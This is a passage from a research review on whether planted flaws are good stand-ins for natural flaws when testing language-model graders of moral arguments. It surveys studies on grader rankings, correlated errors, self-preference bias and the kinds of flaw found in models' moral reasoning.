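The three models rank in the same order on both measures, and the detailed prompt scores higher on both. Across the six graders, the two measures had a correlation of 0.624 and gave the same order for 11 of the 15 possible pairs.

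With only six graders, this agreement could easily be chance. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would still agree on at least 11 of 15 pairs about 14 per cent of the time (98 of the 720 possible orders). A correlation of 0.624 or stronger, in either direction, would occur by chance about 19 per cent of the time. The human labels are also somewhat unreliable. The two experts who read each reported problem gave it the same label only 65 per cent of the time, before a further expert settled their disagreements.

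A larger problem is that precision doesn't count missed flaws. A grader that reports one obvious flaw and misses nine others has perfect precision. The experts judged only the problems that graders reported in the diagrams, so the study cannot show whether graders that catch more planted flaws also catch more natural ones.

The two measures diverge when a grader raises many objections. Suppose each objection has a 10 per cent chance of matching the planted defect. A grader that raises 5 objections will detect 41 per cent of the defects, and one that raises 20 will detect 88 per cent, even though each objection is no more likely to match. Delcourt and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini caught almost as many planted defects as GPT-5.3 Codex but raised many more unsupported objections.

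The automatic scoring may add to the effect. A program counted a defect as detected if the wording of any reported problem was similar enough to a description of the defect, so each extra problem reported gave the program another chance to find a false match. In a hand check of 209 cases, about one in seven of its detections was wrong.

The graders caught 96 to 98 per cent of the elements added from an unrelated subject, but only 62 to 73 per cent of the removed classes, attributes and relationships. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern in radiology reports. Language models caught most of the planted false findings, but they undercounted missing findings when a report was missing several. A test made up mostly of planted additions that don't belong would therefore hide a grader's weakness on omissions.

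### A lead that persisted on natural errors

The third ranking study, *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025), compares the same two methods on planted and natural errors. Both methods label each step in a chain of reasoning as true or false. The simpler one prompts a language model to label all the steps at once. The other, Veracity Search, is the paper's own method. It starts with a guess at the labels and flips them one at a time, tending to keep a change if it raises the probability the model assigns to the labels together with the correct final answer.

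For the planted errors, the researchers took correct chains and negated each step with a probability of one half. For the natural errors, they had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write its own chains. They used logic puzzles about invented creatures (ProntoQA) and everyday questions (CommonsenseQA). This is the share of steps that each method labelled correctly, in per cent, with Qwen3-4B as the grader for the planted errors:

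| | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA: Veracity Search | 91 | 92 |
| ProntoQA: single prompt | 59 | 74 |
| CommonsenseQA: Veracity Search | 94 | 86 |
| CommonsenseQA: single prompt | 52 | 59 |

Veracity Search performed best in every case, but its lead was smaller on natural errors than on planted ones. The lead fell from 32 to 18 points on ProntoQA and from 42 to 27 on CommonsenseQA.

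The columns count true steps labelled as true as well as false steps caught, so they are not detection rates. About half the steps in the planted chains are false, so a method that labels every step true scores about 50 per cent. If only a tenth of the steps in the natural chains are false, the same method scores 90 per cent without catching any errors. The single prompt's improvement from 59 to 74 on ProntoQA may therefore come from a different share of false steps, and it doesn't show that natural errors are easier to find.

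GPT-4.1 labelled the natural chains, and no human checked the labels. Random mistakes in these labels would make the two methods look more alike, so the true lead could be larger. Mistakes that GPT-4.1 shares with one method would favour that method. Kim and colleagues call their results on natural errors preliminary. Veracity Search also needs the correct final answer, which a grader of moral arguments doesn't have.

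Another of their experiments shows that a small lead can depend on where researchers plant the errors. With errors only in the first half of each ProntoQA chain, the single prompt labelled 86 per cent of steps correctly, compared with 77 per cent for a method that labels the steps one after another. With errors only in the second half, the step-by-step method led by 71 per cent to 68, a difference small enough to be chance, since each test used only 100 problems. Veracity Search scored at least 95 per cent and ranked first in both tests.

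### How the evidence on rates and rankings differs

Direct evidence on detection rates mostly counts against using planted errors as stand-ins for natural ones. In the database study, the same score responded very differently to the two kinds of error. There is also no standard discount for converting a detection rate for planted errors into one for natural errors, because planted errors were easier to detect than natural ones in the database study and harder in the code study. The way the researchers chose the errors explains at least part of this difference between the studies.

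The evidence on rankings is more encouraging but less direct. Of the three ranking studies, one used ratings of overall quality, one used precision, and one used another model's labels. None ranked graders by how many human-confirmed natural flaws they caught.

Rankings of graders should carry over from planted to natural flaws better than detection rates do, since the order changes only if the gap between the two rates is larger for one grader than for another. That could happen if a developer trained one grader on planted flaws, as with the basic version of CriticGPT, or if researchers kept only the flaws that one grader had missed. Without such a cause, a wide lead on planted flaws is decent evidence that one grader is better, while a narrow lead is weak evidence. Planted flaws are therefore more useful for rejecting a clearly worse grader than for choosing between two good ones.

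## Errors the grader would make itself

When a model leaves Karim out of a reply without being told to, it does so because its training made such a reply likely. A grader with similar training may find the reply complete for the same reason. Planted flaws don't arise this way, because whoever plants a flaw has to recognise it as one. For example, a researcher who plants an equivocation on "fair" in a reply to Mia knows that it is an equivocation.

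### When the author and the grader have the same weak points

Suppose a set of dilemmas has 100 places where an argument could go wrong. In 80 of them, the author goes wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the grader would miss the flaw 10 per cent of the time. In the other 20, where the mistake is tempting to both the author and the grader, the author goes wrong 50 per cent of the time, and the grader would miss the flaw 60 per cent of the time.

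If a researcher plants one flaw in each place, the grader misses 8 of the 80 flaws in easy places and 12 of the 20 in tempting ones, so it detects 80 per cent of them. Without planting, the author produces on average 4 flaws in the easy places and 10 in the tempting ones. At the same rates, the grader misses 6.4 of these 14, so it detects only 54 per cent of natural flaws.

In general, let a be the chance that the author makes a particular error and m the chance that the grader would miss it. If the researcher plants every possible error equally often, the grader misses a share E[m] of the planted errors. The share of natural errors it misses is

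E[am] / E[a] = E[m] + cov(a, m) / E[a]

The covariance is positive when the grader tends to miss the errors that the author tends to make. In the example it is 0.036. Dividing that by the author's average error rate of 0.14 gives about 26 percentage points, which are added to the 20 per cent of planted flaws that the grader misses.

A second grader might also miss 20 per cent of the planted flaws, but with misses unrelated to the author's errors. It would then catch 80 per cent of both planted and natural flaws. A test using planted flaws would rank the two graders as equal, although the second is 26 points better on this author's natural flaws.

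The covariance can be positive because some flaws are hard for everyone, for instance when a dilemma mentions Karim only once, or because the grader and the author learned the same habits. Switching to a different grader helps only if the cause is shared habits.

### Models trained to flag planted errors

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small language models to notice errors in their own working. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and filling in 4 × 4 Sudoku grids. They planted one to four wrong steps in a fifth of the training solutions, and followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They also trained a second copy of each model on correct solutions only, and used the errors it made as the natural errors.

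For the test, they cut each solution off just after its first error and had the trained model continue. It recognised the error if it continued with the words it had learned. These are three of the results, in per cent:

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100 | 78 |

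To check whether the planted errors in multiplication resembled natural ones, the researchers took 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors at the place where each solution first went wrong. For every model, the planted errors included the exact natural error in at least 95 per cent of cases. Gemma's recognition rate still fell by 63 points, so covering the natural errors was not enough to prevent the drop. The researchers ran no such check for Sudoku, where the planted errors may have been a worse match.

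The likely reason is where the errors occur. The researchers planted errors at random steps, many of which a model can do correctly, whereas a natural error occurs at a step that a copy of the same model has just got wrong. For example, 9,872 + 86,380 is 96,252. If a model can do this sum, a planted answer of 106,252 conflicts with its own result. But if a copy of the model produced 106,252 itself, checking the sum may well give 106,252 again. The correction results fit this explanation. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99 per cent of the planted errors but only 40 per cent of the natural ones, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original error.

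Qwen2.5 may have done better on natural multiplication errors because it is a specialised maths model. The copy of it trained on correct solutions got 92 per cent of the multiplications right, so many of its errors could be slips on problems it can usually solve.

Training could also explain part of the gap. These models were trained only on planted errors, so they may have learned to spot whatever is peculiar to them, much as the basic version of CriticGPT learned to ignore errors that were rare in its training data. A grader that never trained on planted errors might show a smaller gap.

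Wu and colleagues also tried prompting language models to write more realistic errors. The models often announced that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural.

### The same error in someone else's message

A model that checks its own work has a handicap that a separate grader can avoid. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models the same error in two positions, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. The rest of the text was the same. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives the average share of cases, in per cent, in which the models still reached the correct answer:

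| Questions and errors | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own answer | Own answer, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School maths, with planted errors | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths, with errors from real model output | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of the success rate on the model's "own" errors to the success rate on the user's. For the school maths averages, this is 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79 per cent. The average over all models and question sets was 64.5 per cent.

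The models could often correct these errors but didn't when the text was labelled as their own. Adding the word "Wait" removed most of the difference. A grader reads the argument as somebody else's text, even if the same model wrote it in another conversation, so this failure should matter little for grading.

Tsui's test on natural errors is more worrying. Tsui showed each model errors that it had made and left uncorrected, presented as if a user had written them. The models reached the correct answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of cases. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, corrected 6.4 per cent of its own errors on a set of maths problems, but 57.6 per cent of the errors from real model output in the table's last row.

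But a sample of the model's own errors contains only questions it has already got wrong, so hard questions are overrepresented. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a 95 per cent chance of being right on each of 80 and a 5 per cent chance on each of the other 20. It will get about 4 of the 80 and 19 of the 20 wrong. If it tries those 23 again with the same chances, it will get about 5 right, or 21 per cent. If a researcher had instead planted an error in all 100 answers and the model had solved each question afresh, it would have got about 77 per cent right. The rate is 21 rather than 77 per cent even though the model treats its own errors no differently from anyone else's.

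Difficulty seems to matter in Tsui's data. Without the two hardest sources of problems, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 6.4 to 12.5 per cent, though only 64 errors remained. Tsui treats the 4.3 to 10.8 per cent as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The test also required a correct final answer, while a grader only has to notice that something is wrong.

This selection matters when choosing a grader because natural flaws in actual use also cluster where the author has trouble. A grader of similar ability is likely to have trouble there too.

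The exact numbers probably don't carry over to a current grader of moral arguments. Wu and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters, and Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. Both experiments also used mainly arithmetic and logic problems, and in most of the tests the models continued their own working instead of grading a finished argument.

### Graders and their own model family

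In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models grade solutions written by themselves, by models from the same family and by models from other families. Models accepted wrong answers more often from models that tended to write solutions similar to their own, even when the two came from different families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. A grader's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how well it will catch errors made by models from its own family.

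Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. For outputs that failed a criterion, they measured how often each grader wrongly passed them, then divided the grader's rate on its own outputs by its rate on unrelated models' outputs. A ratio above 1 means the grader misses its own failures more often than those of unrelated models. On code, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of twelve graders. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. On simple instructions, such as using no commas, the ratio was clearly above 1 for only two graders.

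The ratio of 20 probably overstates the effect of authorship. GPT-5's verdicts on code were right 97 per cent of the time, so it rarely passed other models' failures, and its own failures probably came on unusually hard problems. Pombal and colleagues report that the preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio doesn't compare failures on the same problem.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model voted for its own wrong answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. On one set of exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65 per cent of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 42 per cent. On average, the comparison accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods had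 measured.

This is good evidence that graders' apparent preference for their own text mostly has another explanation, but not that a grader's errors are independent of the author's. If two models make the same mistake, a grader that would also make it may accept both answers, and the comparison then cancels out the effect that matters here. For example, a grader that overlooks Karim will pass any reply that leaves him out, whoever wrote it.

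Several studies measure graders' preference for their own or their family's answers instead of missed errors. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how graders from four model families treated the same candidates. Each family's candidate got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own family's grader. The grader also predicted text from its own family more easily, giving each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability on average. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model on a panel grading medical answers ranked its own answer higher than the other graders did.

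By contrast, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such leniency when graders followed a rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. The study had only one model per family, and average marks cannot show whether a grader missed the errors it would have made itself.

Planted flaws also cannot show whether graders miss errors they would make themselves. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* tests whether graders favour agents from their own model family. Because the researchers planted the faults, the test could detect leniency towards those agents but not a shared tendency to make the same mistakes.

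### Errors that models from different companies share

A grader from another company may not be independent of the model that wrote the argument. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance, presumably partly because some wrong options are more tempting to everyone. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company. When the researchers used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, wrong answers that matched the key were marked as correct.

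More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n graders with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent graders is roughly

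n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. If all three approve an argument, their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent approvals would be.

A grader whose mistakes differ from the author's is not much use if it makes too many of them. The errors of five small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models, but the small models were right only 66 per cent of the time. A majority vote of eleven leading and small models was right in 91.5 per cent of cases, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone.

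These correlations are between pairs of graders, so they only suggest how closely a grader's misses track an author's errors. Graders can also seem to err together because the answer key is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors in two kinds of automatic grader and listed several possible causes, including overly literal reading, unwritten marking conventions, shared training and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not separate them. Separating the causes would be even harder for moral arguments, because when several graders disagree with a panel of philosophers, the panel may be wrong.

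### Human graders who share a model's intuitions

Human graders are an obvious remedy, and they seem to differ from models in useful ways. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that language models' ratings of another model's behaviour tended to agree with how that model described itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. In Zhu and Lazar's comparison, philosophers and models also left different considerations out of their checklists.

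But language models learn from human writing and human ratings, so people and models will share many moral habits. Lu and colleagues note that people, too, tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. A person whose first thought is that friends should help Jo may agree with the reply before asking who else would be worse off, while someone who thinks first about consent may ask about Karim straight away. The two could be equally good at spotting planted equivocations. None of these experiments measured how much a shared moral outlook affects human graders.

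A grader can share the author's intuition without making a mistake. One way to tell a missed flaw from a moral disagreement is to point out the supposed flaw afterwards. If someone mentions Karim and the grader says "of course, they should have asked him," the grader missed a flaw. If the grader replies that flatmates owe each other this kind of help whether or not anyone asks them, the grader and the researcher disagree about ethics, and counting the reply as a missed flaw would assume that the researcher is right.

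A detection rate on natural flaws depends on both the grader and the author of the arguments. A person could be good at grading one model and poor at grading another whose moral outlook is closer to their own. Recruiting graders with different outlooks should help catch flaws that only some people find tempting, but not flaws that nearly everyone overlooks.

The same problem affects people who collect natural flaws for a test. If they share the model's intuitions, they will leave out many flaws that similar graders would miss, and planted flaws will look like better stand-ins than they are.

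## The flaws found in language models' moral reasoning

Evidence on the natural flaws in language models' moral arguments comes from separate experiments, each designed to detect one or two kinds of flaw. These experiments show which flaws occur, but not what share of all natural flaws each kind makes up. A researcher would need those shares to reweight a grader's score on planted flaws. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

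### Missing considerations

*MOREBENCH* is the largest source on omissions like the reply that leaves out Karim, Mia's other flatmate. Its philosophers sorted their criteria into five groups, and a language model checked the reasoning of 14 models against the criteria for 500 dilemmas. These are the percentages of criteria that the models met. If a criterion describes a fault, a model meets it by avoiding the fault.

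| What the criteria ask for | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
| Clear, well-supported reasoning | 53.6 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
| Helpful advice | 50.1 | 27.0 | 71.1 |
| No illegal or harmful advice | 81.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 |

The models did worst at explaining how considerations affect one another. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves and then do worse in their next tournament. GPT-5 mini made this connection. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often recommended a compromise without giving concrete steps.

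These scores are for thinking traces, the reasoning that a model writes before its reply. A consideration missing from the trace can still appear in the reply, and for closed models the trace is usually only a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 32 per cent of the criteria on relevant considerations, the lowest share of any model, but it came first when Zhu and Lazar rescored the open answers of 13 models. The patients that Gemini 2.5 Flash omitted were also missing from a trace, so its reply may have mentioned them.

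Length also affects the scores. In the Claude 4, GPT-oss and Qwen3 families, the smallest model scored highest overall, perhaps because smaller models write out more of their steps and so touch on more criteria.

### The reply by Zhu and Lazar

Zhu and Lazar argue that results like these underestimate the models, partly because the philosophers' task was to list everything relevant to a dilemma, while the models' task was to give a useful answer to it. Few people would want an answer that covered all 23 points of an average *MOREBENCH* checklist.

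They therefore had seven models write checklists of their own for 100 of the dilemmas. This table shows how much of the philosophers' checklists the models covered, in per cent, with important criteria counting for more:

| Model | In its own checklist | In its open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
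| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. That may be right, but a long list of general points, whoever wrote it, will match much of what a philosopher writes. The grading model also applied an easier test to the lists, checking whether a list expressed the same underlying point as the philosopher's criterion, whereas an open answer had to meet the criterion itself.

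Even if many omissions don't come from gaps in a model's knowledge, they can still make its advice bad. A model that would list Karim in a checklist but leaves him out of its reply has still given Mia bad advice. Leaving out a minor point is not a flaw. An omission seems to be a flaw only if the missing consideration could change the advice or ought to qualify it. The *MOREBENCH* weights reflect this distinction only roughly.

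Zhu and Lazar also object that many of the philosophers' criteria are too demanding. They found 5,181 pairs in which a philosopher's criterion and a model's criterion made much the same point, then checked the same answer against both. The answers met 81.4 per cent of the philosophers' versions and 89.4 per cent of the models' versions. In one dilemma, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college. The philosopher's criterion requires an honest assessment of whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large, active dog. An answer that failed this criterion passed the model's version, which requires only that the answer consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit it.

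The philosophers were also told that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria against this rule and rewrote the ones that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Together they changed 44.0 per cent of the criteria. One original criterion, for a dilemma about refusing medication, required the answer to explain that refusing would leave the therapist with an unclear path forward. The new version requires the answer to give the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options. With the rewritten checklists, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100.

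The 44 per cent figure depends on a strict judge. When three models had to agree that a criterion was too specific, only 23.8 per cent of the philosophers' criteria failed, compared with 5.8 per cent of the models' criteria. All three judges passed fewer of the philosophers' criteria than of any model's, though this could partly reflect a preference for the way models write.

Rewriting can also hide real omissions. Suppose a checklist for Mia's dilemma requires the reply to mention that Karim hasn't agreed to pay more. An editor might generalise this to "considers how the decision affects other people." The reply that forgets Karim would then pass, because it mentions Jo's worries. So the original checklists probably count too many omissions and the rewritten ones too few. The models' open answers miss about 29 per cent of the available credit on the original checklists and about 11 per cent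 on the rewritten ones.

Philosophers wrote two good arguments of around 500 words for each of 30 *MOREBENCH* dilemmas, one for each possible conclusion. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as the paper's description suggests, the philosophers missed nearly half of the credit. The formula as printed can also give scores from −1 to 1, in which case they missed about a quarter. Either way, good human arguments leave out much of what is on the checklists, so a missing item does not by itself show that an argument is flawed.

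### Irrelevant details

Most tests use tidy dilemmas in which nearly every detail matters. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that Lazar worked on, examined what happens when dilemmas are less tidy. It reports two experiments with six models. The first used 12 published dilemmas. The second used 12 new stories with less morally loaded wording, in which irrelevant details surrounded the relevant ones. Members of the public then read pairs of answers, some by models and some by people, and chose the one that better identified the morally important features.

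The study gives each model a coefficient β that compares it with the human answers. The chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to a human one is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β))

In the first experiment, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33, so raters would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time. Four of the six models beat the human answers and none did significantly worse. In the second experiment, no model beat the human answers and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 53 to 41 per cent and DeepSeek V3 from 54 to 47, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was at 45 per cent. Models and people explained about equally well why the features they had picked were important, so the models' weakness seems to be in finding the relevant features, not in reasoning about them.

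These differences are modest, and the human answers had an advantage because Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several for each story but used each model's first attempt. The stories and the human writers also changed between the experiments, so part of the drop could come from better human answers in the second. Professional philosophers did no better than other people, but this may reflect the raters' tastes as much as the philosophers' skill.

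In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant experience before a moral dilemma. A model might read a short text about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, then the word "Later", and then a choice such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. They used 30 texts and 30 images, and left out anything serious enough to excuse a person from their duties, such as a death in the family.

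When neither option was clearly right, the texts moved the probability of choosing a given option by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. When one option was clearly right, unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose it. Most of that drop was not due to unpleasantness, because unpleasant texts lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did. The mood of the text mattered more in another test, where models judged other people's behaviour. After reading an unpleasant text, Gemma 3 4B was 48 points more likely to call an action wrong than after reading no text, and 53 points more likely than after reading a neutral one.

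Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and for two of them it increased the effect. GPT-4.1 was steadier than the three small models in the main experiment, so the problem may be smaller in large models.

Sometimes the distractor is visible in the argument. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood because of an untidy roommate, and a careful grader could object to that sentence. But often the argument may contain nothing to object to. When the models judged longer stories from Reddit and gave short reasons, the distractors moved the probabilities of their verdicts by up to 28 points on average, but the moral values in their reasons didn't change significantly.

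### Answers that depend on how someone asks

Suppose Mia asks, "Should I agree to pay more?" and gets the answer no from the model. She then asks, "Should I refuse to pay more?" and gets no again. She can't follow both answers, even though each might come with decent reasons.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found a bias towards answering "no" in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. An early version of their study, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compares models with 285 people in the United States on 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that people did not share this bias. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

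The models preferred inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. A preference for inaction need not be a flaw, since many philosophers hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but this one is harder to defend. The models also showed both biases on reworded dilemmas and on everyday conflicts from Reddit. Chatbot training may be one cause, because the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases and the version without that training had neither.

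Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

Training can remove one inconsistency and leave others in place. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 4 4B, by rewarding it for arguments that it rated highly itself. They then compared it with the original model on several tests. The results are in per cent:

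| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5 | 53.4 |

This model may agree with Jo that her flatmates should help with the rent, but also agree with Karim that he owes her nothing if he tells it the same story. Accepting the user's framing can also make a model leave things out. Mia asks whether *she* should agree, and a model that treats the question as one between her and Jo may never discuss Karim.

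Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model cut changes of verdict to 2.1 per cent and siding with the narrator to 26.8 per cent, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent of cases. Checking only whether the verdict survived a change of order would have shown a large improvement without revealing the framing problem.

The framing results are less certain than the others because the model under test scored its own answers. A larger model's scores for the same answers confirmed that training made the problem worse. The experiment did not test whether a model abandons a sound argument when a user keeps pushing back.

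### Reasons that may not fit the choice

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* is the main source for the claim that some models' reasons don't match their choices. It uses the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to universal ethical principles at stage 6. Thirteen models gave more than 600 responses to six classic dilemmas, and a language model assigned a stage to each response. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86 per cent of the responses, compared with about 20 per cent for people.

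The models' reasons mostly fit their actions, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave reasons from stages 5 and 6 for actions that the study considers more typical of stages 3 and 4.

This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it may seem, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. In one of the dilemmas, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. He might refuse because theft is illegal, or because he believes that everyone's property rights deserve respect, and the first reason belongs to a lower stage than the second. A high-stage argument for a supposedly low-stage action can therefore be coherent. A reply that gives reasons for stealing the drug but advises Heinz not to would be a clearer mismatch, but comparing stages can't identify such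 replies.

The study also found that each model reasoned at almost the same stage in all six dilemmas, and took this as a sign that models repeat a learned style. That is possible, but a model could also appeal to universal principles in every dilemma and still use different principles for different dilemmas.

### Where each flaw is visible

A grader can see some of these flaws in a single sentence. Others become visible only when the grader compares the whole answer with the dilemma, or compares several answers from the same model:

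| Flaw | Where it is visible | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Using an irrelevant detail as a reason | One sentence | The sentence and the dilemma |
| Leaving out an important person or consideration | Whole answer | The answer and the dilemma |
| Missing how two considerations affect each other | Whole answer | The answer and the dilemma |
| Accepting a doubtful framing of the problem | Whole answer | The answer and the user's question |
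| Giving reasons that support a different choice | Whole answer | The reasons and the advice |
| Changing the verdict with the order, labels or wording | Several answers | Answers to equivalent questions |
| Changing the verdict after an irrelevant experience | Usually several answers | Answers with and without the experience |
| Siding with whoever tells the story | Several answers | Answers to each party's version |
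| Preferring inaction regardless of the reasons | Several answers | Answers to many dilemmas |

Flaws that appear only when several answers are compared complicate detection rates. Suppose a model recommends one option in a hard dilemma, then recommends the other when the order of the options is reversed. If both options are defensible, both arguments may be sound. The model is inconsistent, but neither text contains the inconsistency, so a grader that reads only one of them and finds nothing wrong has not missed a flaw.

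If a model changes its verdict on a dilemma where one option is clearly right, at least one of its two answers must be wrong, and a grader could catch the error by reading that answer alone. To measure fairly how often a grader of single arguments detects natural flaws, a researcher should therefore count the wrong answer to an easy dilemma as a flaw but leave out a change of verdict on a hard one.

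*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related difficulty, the "facsimile problem", which it credits to Haas and colleagues. A model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. A good imitation of a sound argument is also sound, so a grader can detect the imitation only by checking whether the model applies the same principles in other cases.

### How planted fallacies compare

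A researcher who plants flaws in moral arguments can take them from the fallacies listed in logic textbooks. These typically include equivocation, personal attacks, circular arguments, hasty generalisations, slippery slopes, false dilemmas and straw men. Most fit into a sentence or two, like the planted equivocation on "fair" in the reply to Mia.

The flaws in the experiments mostly don't fit into a sentence or two. The closest match is the false dilemma, the assumption that there are only two options. A model that accepts a user's framing can easily commit it, for example by treating paying the full £75 and paying nothing as Mia's only choices. The appeal to emotion is a more distant match. In the textbook version, the argument itself contains language meant to stir the reader's feelings, which a grader can see. In the experiments by Shaw and colleagues, the emotional text came before the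 dilemma and might leave no trace in the argument.

Lists of textbook fallacies rarely include overlooking a person the case affects, such as a flatmate, because that is a failure of attention to the case and not a recognisable form of bad argument. Nobody can plant a change of verdict in a single argument, because it takes at least two arguments to show one. A set of planted textbook fallacies would therefore contain no examples of several flaws that models are known to have, and reweighting the scores could not make up for the missing examples.

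But this doesn't show that fallacies are rare in models' moral arguments. None of these experiments counted equivocations or straw men in models' open answers, and Zhu and Lazar say their checklist method can't test for logical fallacies. The earlier example of Graders A and B used invented shares of fallacies and omissions, and the studies so far don't provide real ones.

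## Whether the coupling argument holds for moral arguments

Because of the coupling effect, software testers can plant only small faults and still hope to learn about bugs that nobody planted. If something similar held for moral arguments, a researcher could plant only equivocations and bad inferences and still learn which graders will notice an omission, such as a reply that leaves out Karim.

For graders, the argument would run like this:

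1. Language models' moral arguments are nearly sound, so a few small changes would fix them.
2. The natural flaws in them are combinations of small flaws like the ones that researchers plant.
3. A grader that catches the small flaws separately also catches them in combination.

If all three are true, a grader that catches the planted flaws will catch the natural ones too.

### Nearly sound arguments

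Models' high scores on the rewritten *MOREBENCH* checklists are the best evidence that their arguments are nearly sound. But Zhu and Lazar say the checklists don't test for fallacies or whether the recommendation fits the reasoning before it. The scores therefore suggest that the answers contain most of the right material, but are weaker evidence that the arguments are sound.

In one respect, it is easier for a moral argument to be nearly sound than for a program to be nearly correct. A program has to meet one specification, but a dilemma like Mia's may have several sound arguments that reach different verdicts, and a reply only has to be close to one of them. The reply that forgets Karim would be sound with one added sentence: "Ask Karim before you agree, because he would be paying £75 more too."

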